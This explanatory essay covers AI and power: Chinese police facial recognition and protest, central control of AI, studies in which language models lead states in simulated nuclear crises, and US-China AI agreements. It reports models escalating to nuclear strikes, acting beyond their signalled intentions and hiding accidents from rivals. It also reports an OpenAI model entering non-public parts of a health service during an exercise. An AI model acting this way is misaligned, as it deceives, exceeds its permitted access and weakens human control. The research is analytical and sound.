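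Their strongest test used local weather to predict which prefectures would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy facial recognition. Unrest predicted this way also increased purchases, by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if those weather patterns affected police budgets other than through unrest, but the results barely changed when the researchers accounted for local income and revenue.

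The effect on later protests was harder to measure, because the places that bought the most facial recognition were also the most prone to unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that favoured protest, and found that it had less effect where the police had already bought more of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the reduction was larger when police had bought cameras as well. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

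This is fairly good evidence that the technology suppressed protest, though less secure than the evidence on purchases. Nobody controlled the weather, but police forces chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have adopted other methods at the same time. The estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis and passed it in some others. News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

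The suppliers gained too. In the two years after a company's first security contract with a prefecture that had recently had unrest, it produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. To check whether any government contract would have had the same effect, the researchers compared these companies with others that had won contracts from non-security agencies in similarly troubled places. The security contracts led to about ten more products in the simplest comparison, but only about four more after allowing for company size and contract value, and one version of that smaller estimate could have been due to chance. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality.

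Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads governments to buy facial recognition, and these purchases reduce unrest and help companies develop better tools. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Their data end before governments could buy language models able to read and summarise messages on a large scale. Police use facial recognition to find out who was at a protest, but language models might also help them find people who are still planning one.

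### Speed, safety and the cost of silence

Supporters of central control argue first that it is quick and consistent. Ten offices that each report to a centre need ten lines of communication, but they need 45 if every office deals directly with every other. A centre can also make the offices follow compatible plans and treat similar people alike.

A more serious argument for central control is that it could protect against harmful uses. Goldfarb, who expects AI to spread power more widely than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do, warns that this spread could also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and build advanced weapons. If one user in a million would use a powerful model to build a weapon, a hundred million users would include about a hundred such people. They could do so even if everyone else behaved well, so supporters of central control want an authority that can restrict the most dangerous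 capabilities at their source.

Opponents reply that a centre's mistakes affect everyone. Suppose each of 100 café managers has an independent 10% chance of misjudging next year's demand. About ten cafés will probably do badly, and comparing them with the others will show what went wrong. If headquarters decides for all 100 with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that every café fails together, leaving none that chose differently for comparison. A better forecast would make this less likely, but the centre would have to be much more accurate than the managers to make up for the risk of losing the whole chain.

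A centre that silences dissent also loses information. Beraja and colleagues cite research arguing that China's central government can use news of local unrest to discover problems that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition prevents a protest against a corrupt official, the corruption continues and the central government may not hear about it. Economic centralisation can also weaken criticism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect companies that gain control of markets to have more money for lobbying and, in some cases, more influence over what the public reads. A later section covers whether someone could use AI to seize power outright.

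The case for central control is stronger for banning a few dangerous uses of AI than for running an economy. To stop people from using AI to design a weapon, an authority needs to recognise a short list of requests, whereas planning production requires detailed local knowledge, such as which ships have spare room. But even a narrow ban requires some monitoring, and an authority that nobody can overrule could extend the ban to its critics' requests.

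## Language models as national leaders in simulated nuclear crises

No authority can impose a settlement on two nuclear-armed states the way a government can impose decisions on its own people. Each state has to judge what the other will do, and a mistake could kill millions of people. Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so some have had language models play the leaders in simulated ones. These simulations show how models behave as adversaries, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if real leaders took advice from AI.

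### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but State Beta had a much larger army.

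Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model went through three stages:

1. Reflection: it assessed the situation, its own judgement and its rival's credibility.
2. Forecast: it predicted the rival's next action.
3. Decision: it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match.

The rival saw the signal only afterwards, together with the action.

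Payne adapted the 30 possible actions from the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, an American strategist who pictured conflict as a series of steps leading to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for scoring but showed the models only written descriptions.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
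| 3 to 100 | Eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Four ways to signal or threaten nuclear use without a strike |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The state that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions' numbers. Threats at 850 and 950 counted as 350 until a state had used a nuclear weapon. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise, the state with more territory won when the game ended, after 12 to 20 turns in games with a deadline and 40 turns in the others.

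Any action at 125 or above also had a 5 to 15% chance of being accidentally raised by one to three steps. The state that chose the action learned that the increase was an accident, but its rival saw only the more extreme action.

### Deadlines and nuclear use

The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins, but includes them when counting escalation.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1000 |
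|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Claude won every open-ended game but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. With so few games, these changes could be luck. If deadlines made no difference, changes as large as these would each occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is much clearer. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended games, counting both sides of the game against itself, and in all eight with a deadline.

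The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mineral deposits, where the instructions did not urge nuclear use. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. On that turn, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This resembles the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when a player can no longer benefit later from showing restraint.

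At least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of games, and 850 or above in 76%. The 95% may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. The share of individual choices at 450 or above was much lower, at most 11%. Payne counted 28 such actions that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also went that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 658 choices.

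Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. The other two were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one case and strikes on military targets in the other, and the software raised both to full-scale nuclear war. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that only nine steps separate the mildest nuclear action from the most extreme, so an accidental escalation of up to three steps is large.

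No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times. Payne calls this pattern "somewhat alarming", but the scoring partly explains it. A state that made a concession lost territory and could get nothing in return, since the states had no way to sign a treaty or divide the disputed land. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the tournament can't show whether these models would accept a compromise that left both sides better off.

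### Threats and reputations

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that a threat works only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. A leader can therefore gain by visibly giving up the option of backing down. In the tournament, models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time and otherwise held steady or escalated. After actions at 450 or above, rivals de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

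Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The 73% figure doesn't quite establish this, because it includes rivals that carried on as before. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result mostly reflects how rivals responded to one model that often failed to act on its threats. It would help to know how often rivals de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

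In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was credible because it signalled restraint and then showed it, but this taught its opponents that they could safely push harder. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it often went further than it had announced. Kahn used the term escalation dominance for the advantage of a side that can credibly escalate further than its opponent. GPT-5.2 had stronger nuclear forces than its opponents in many of these games, but this did not give it escalation dominance because they did not expect it to use those forces.

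Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are only two games, but they fit the explanation that trusting what a rival says is reassuring only if the rival says it will hold back.

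### An accident that looked like an attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how leaders misread one another, for instance by taking a rival's defensive preparations as a plan to attack. Payne's hidden accidents create a similar problem. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 led a rising power and Claude led the dominant power it was challenging. By turn 5, the following had happened:

1. Claude chose a nuclear-level action, and the software replaced it with a more extreme one. Only Claude learned that this was an accident.
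2. GPT-5.2 received a record of what Claude had signalled and what it had done. The record showed any gap between them but not the cause.
3. In its reflection, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had "already introduced limited nuclear use" and showed "a consistent escalation bias". It did not consider an accident.
4. The software passed this assessment, word for word, to the stages in which GPT-5.2 predicted Claude's next action and chose its own.

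Claude could have explained the accident in a public statement but didn't. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival about one, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so.

GPT-5.2's suspicion was mistaken but not unreasonable. Suppose a rival deliberately exceeds its signals on 20 turns out of 100, and an accident affects 10% of the other 80. Then 8 of the 28 surprises are accidents, or 29%. Claude exceeded its signals 70% of the time in the middle range of the ladder. At that rate, only 3 of 73 surprises would be accidents, or 4%. A habit of deception therefore makes a state's accidents more dangerous, because its rivals have good reason to think they are deliberate.

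Admitting the accident might not have helped much. A state that had attacked on purpose could claim the same thing, so the rival would need some way to check the claim, such as access to the records of the unit that fired.

Accidents also complicate Payne's account of deception. On turn 19 of another game, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets (725) and chose the same action, but an accident turned it into an attack on cities. Payne lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1000, and presents the turn as a case of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. GPT-5.2 did move suddenly to nuclear strikes, but the accident caused the gap between its signal and its action. If the other records also list actions after accidents, some of the apparent deception in the tournament was accidental too.

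### From a game to a real decision

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is right, and the scoring makes the games even less informative about people. A state gained territory for destroying its rival's cities, and the rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched a full attack on the same turn. Payne also had no human players, so people given the same rules and deadline might have used nuclear weapons in the game too.

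The models were also playing characters. The instructions described Beta's leader as unpredictable and ambitious, with a high tolerance for risk, and told Alpha's leader to worry about looking weak. Each model kept much of its own style whichever state it led, so the roles don't explain the differences between models, though they could have made all the models more aggressive.

Panda and Reddie suggest that training data is another reason models escalate. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie acknowledge how uncertain any account of a model's reasoning is.

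These objections matter less if the question is how a model would behave as an adviser, because the model's tendencies are then part of what is being studied. But newer models have replaced all three that Payne used, and the tournament tested each of those three in only a few situations. Other simulations help show which results depend on the set-up.

### What changes the results

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one without further training based on human ratings, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security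 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and sensitive to the wording of the scenario.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, describes games between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first two games, AI players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Two games are thin evidence, but they suggest that an instruction to win may contribute more to escalation than the weapons available.

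A much larger test supports the same conclusion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and asked what a named country should do, with no score to maximise. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. Telling GPT-5.2, one of the eight, that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate at which it recommended nuclear threats or use by only 4.2 percentage points.

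Part of the contrast with Payne comes from his counting nuclear use per game rather than per decision. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is about half of Payne's 95%, so the rules, roles and rising tension probably explain much of the rest.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, instead tested nine models in a scenario designed to favor a nuclear strike. It was the final round, the opponent had no nuclear weapons, and the state the models advised expected them to win. When their side was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but it did so 90% of the time when its side was losing. These rates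 may not carry over to a real decision, because the experiment presented the choice as a move in a board game after several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

Small changes in the instructions greatly changed how often Sonnet launched. Translating the prompt into Japanese cut its launch rate from 40% to zero when its side was winning. In a separate test with an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. But five models launched in most cases in every language, so translating the prompt is not a dependable safeguard.

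More deliberate changes can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. However, the researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would also have scored well.

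Changing the rules had a smaller effect in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game played by newer models such as GPT-5.5. The designers halved the strength of each side's base to make conventional conquest easier. In 36 matches under the revised rules, 78% ended in a nuclear victory, compared with 85% across all versions. Only one of the 36 ended in peace. Nuclear weapons may still have been the best way to win.

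In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16–33%. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about as often. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, though the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. It is hard to say how much the models differed from people, because a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

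### AI as a military adviser

In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter listed by the research organisation RAND, Mazarr (2026) considers a future in which governments rely on AI models to plan their strategy, mostly against other governments' models. The models exchange dozens of moves a day and constantly probe for an advantage. Leaders could take back control, but they hesitate because their rivals are moving at machine speed. In Mazarr's trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, even models that recognised the risk of escalation could be drawn into escalating. Mazarr describes this evidence as anecdotal.

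The argument about speed doesn't depend on those trials. Each government might prefer a slower exchange in which people have time to think, yet fear that it would lose by slowing down alone. This is a stag hunt if each would slow down once it was sure the other had, and a prisoner's dilemma if each would still keep moving fast. Payne's tournament can't show which is the case, because each side had to wait for the other every turn.

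Present use is far more limited. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. Armed forces do use AI for decision support, to help staff analyse a situation or prepare options. Axios reports that the American military used Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks a model for ways to deter an attack.

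That officer's model isn't competing for territory and can't order a strike. People can also consult allies, wait for better intelligence or send a private message, none of which was on Payne's list of actions. The officer's model is more like the simulated leaders in the earlier stages of each turn, when they judged a rival's intentions and predicted its next move. A model that mistook an accident for an attack, as GPT-5.2 did, could mislead the leader it advises without recommending nuclear use.

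In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Having a human make the decision only partly protects against these risks. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues on judging AI behaviour, people with AI help became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, even without the pressure of a possible missile attack.

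Inconsistent advice is another danger. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. In 24% of the escalation cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An officer who asks once would see only one of these answers. If a model gives the nuclear answer in one run out of five, the officer has a 20% chance of getting it and wouldn't know that the model usually recommends a non-nuclear response. Asking repeatedly would reveal the disagreement, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

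Researchers disagree about how to respond to these findings. Elbaum and Panter consider military adoption inevitable and prefer better instructions to restrictions. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument for the system's safety that others can audit. Until one exists, Matlin would use such games only to look for failures in the models. Matlin's stricter standard seems right for advice during a crisis, when there may be no time to discover that the advice was wrong. Payne's hidden accidents would make a useful test, since an adviser should at least raise the possibility that a rival did not mean to escalate.

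## The United States and China: rivalry and agreement over AI

In Payne's simulated crises, no model warned its rival that an escalation was an accident. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings about incidents involving AI. The two countries are also competing to lead in AI. The United States restricts the chips China can buy and accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and China has drafted its own export controls. Each government has to decide how far to rely on promises from a rival that might gain by breaking them.

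### Agreements from Lima to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had held a round of AI talks in Geneva that May, but no second round followed before Biden left office.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials consider the talks useful because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

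Chinese and U.S. officials held the first AI dialogue of the new series in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the results of the visit: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

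According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that name. Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording is harmless so far, but the two governments may also differ over which systems a warning should cover.

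### What the November meeting settled

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

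Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" starts without a human. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first rule but probably not the second. Navies have relied on such guns for decades, so the leaders more likely meant the second. Under either version, a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, whereas the 2024 statement called for human control, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

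It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks due that month. In October, China's foreign ministry would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to an unnamed "competent department", as Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue take place?* (2026) reports. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders' conversation may have replaced that round, or officials may have met without announcing it. Bessent described only one new AI commitment in any detail, the one on military decisions.

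### Chips, copying and China's own controls

The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Developers need thousands of such chips to train a leading AI model, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Commerce Department cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons, human rights abuses and faster military decisions. In 2026, Bessent put more emphasis on the American lead in AI, arguing that it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

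Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Through these controls, Washington gives up gains from trade because it wants to stay ahead, and only one country can be ahead. The ban will restrain China less if Chinese chips improve. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

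Chinese companies can also learn directly from American models through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

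Chinese officials defended distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, so this is weak evidence either way. If Washington is right, chip controls alone will not preserve the American lead, because distillation lets developers skip some of the expensive trial and error.

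In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not using it through a website, app or programming interface. Foreign developers could therefore still query Chinese models from abroad, which is all that distillation requires. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

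China also objects to the alliances Washington is building. After the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *Both sides in communication about the China–US leaders' meeting*). Beijing's own draft controls are in tension with that principle.

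### What each promise requires, and what a rival can check

The promises the two countries have made so far concern who makes military decisions and how the governments communicate. None of them limits how capable either country's AI may become.

| Commitment | What it requires | What the other side could check | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Public doctrine and perhaps some exercises | How far AI may shape the warnings and options that person sees |
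| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Officials meet and exchange views | Whether meetings happen | Who attends, and how often |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Each government can alert the other | Whether anyone answers | Which incidents count, who staffs it, and what follows an alert |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026, as Bessent describes it) | A person takes part in at least the major decisions | Very little | What counts as major, and what the person must do |

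The missing definition of an incident could soon matter. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the service had been Chinese. If the threshold for warnings were high, Chinese officials might discover the intrusion themselves and have to guess its purpose. A low threshold would produce many more warnings, each revealing something about what American models can do.

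It is especially hard to verify that people, rather than AI systems, make military decisions. An inspector could watch an exercise in which an officer approves every strike, but the armed forces could change the software the next day. Inspecting the real command system could expose its weaknesses, so neither government is likely to allow it. Even honest compliance may achieve little if an officer has only ten seconds to decide whether to approve the system's recommendation.

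Limits on training would be easier to check because they concern physical chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run produced each record. If a forbidden run used 2% of a country's registered chips, and each of those chips held a record that revealed the run, inspecting 100 registered chips at random would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them.

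This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory. American export controls could make that harder by pushing China to make more of its own chips. Nvidia's sales records help trace its chips, but foreign inspectors would need China's cooperation to get similar records for Chinese-made chips. Checks on training also can't show how an army uses a finished model.

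### Why a warning channel helps with accidents but not with cheating

In the repeated game from the first section, cooperation requires more patience when cheating is harder to detect. With the same payoffs, a government that expects to be caught cheating half the time will cooperate only if it values the next round at least 0.67 times as much as the present one. If it expects to be caught only one time in 20, which may be realistic for a promise about military software, the threshold rises to 0.95.

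That calculation leaves out accidents. Let *a* be the chance in each round that an accident looks like cheating and ends cooperation, and let *d* be the chance that real cheating ends it. With the same payoffs, cooperation requires

*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d* − 2*a*).

Accidents reduce the difference between how the other side treats an honest partner and a cheat. They also make cooperation likely to end sooner, so there is less future benefit to protect.

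Suppose *d* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.77, and two honest governments would cooperate for ten rounds on average before an accident made them stop. If a channel lets them explain four accidents out of five, *a* falls to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.68, and cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average.

The channel doesn't raise *d*, because a government that cheats on purpose won't report itself. It could lower *d*, since a government caught cheating can claim it was an accident. If that excuse works two times in five, *d* falls to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 0.79, slightly worse than with no channel. Warnings are therefore more useful when they come with evidence, such as logs showing what the model did and when its operator tried to stop it.

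A government caught breaking a promise about AI could also lose benefits in other parts of the relationship, such as trade, and this can discourage cheating. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that earlier meetings produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027.

But linking the issues also means that a quarrel over something else could close the AI channel just when it would be most valuable. In August 2022, China cancelled several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary.

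### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. They used a pair of teleprinters because people can mishear speech or reply too hastily. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages around the clock to check that the line worked.

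The American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, four years after it was created, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent a message on the first morning. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that an officer there phoned to ask what to do.

In six days, Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages, which the State Department later published in its *Foreign Relations of the United States* series. The closest parallel to an AI incident came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship, and Moscow or Cairo could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently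 attacked in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare Johnson's explanation with what the aircraft did. After an AI incident, a government might have much less evidence for checking the other side's explanation. If a model breaks into a power company's network, the intrusion may look the same whether the model acted alone or a spy directed it.

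Two days later, Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson replied that Israel was about to stop, and moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. Nobody can tell how the crisis would have gone without the hotline, and Israel had by then taken most of the territory it wanted. The episode is better evidence that the hotline helped leaders explain a sudden military movement than that it prevented a war.

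In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The American and Chinese governments have published nothing as specific for AI. EconoTimes summarises an argument by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A similar rule for AI might cover any model that is out of its operator's control and active on the other country's networks, and require the notifying government to report what it is doing to stop the model.

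### Narrow talks or binding limits

Supporters of narrow talks argue that technical cooperation requires less trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

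Exchanges of this kind can benefit both countries, because each is safer if the other's models stay under control. But a method for finding dangerous abilities can also help a developer strengthen those abilities, which limits what either side will share.

The American government also opposes broader rules on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China to keep communicating with the US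 through AI dialogue* (2026), but that preference doesn't commit China to any particular limit.

Others argue that narrow talks leave out the greatest danger, which is that developers will build AI systems nobody can control. Sharing test methods would not stop a government from taking that risk if it feared falling behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would cap the scale of AI training and monitor large groups of chips.

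But a cap would create a strong temptation to cheat. In the first section's example, the immediate gain from cheating equals the loss in each later round once cooperation ends. If a secret training run could give one country a lasting lead, the gain might be five times that loss. Cooperation would then require a *δ* of 0.83 instead of 0.5, even if cheating were certain to be detected, and 0.85 with the 87% chance of detection from the inspection example.

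A cap is easier to sustain if governments believe that uncontrolled AI would harm the country that built it as much as its rival, because they would then gain little from cheating. If they believe instead that the first country to build it will control it, even good inspections may not be enough to prevent cheating. Evidence from shared safety tests could change those beliefs, so narrow talks on such tests might make binding limits more feasible.

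Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. His claim is most plausible for nuclear weapons, since neither country gains from letting software start a nuclear war. It is less plausible in a fast conventional battle, where waiting for a human to decide could mean losing a ship.

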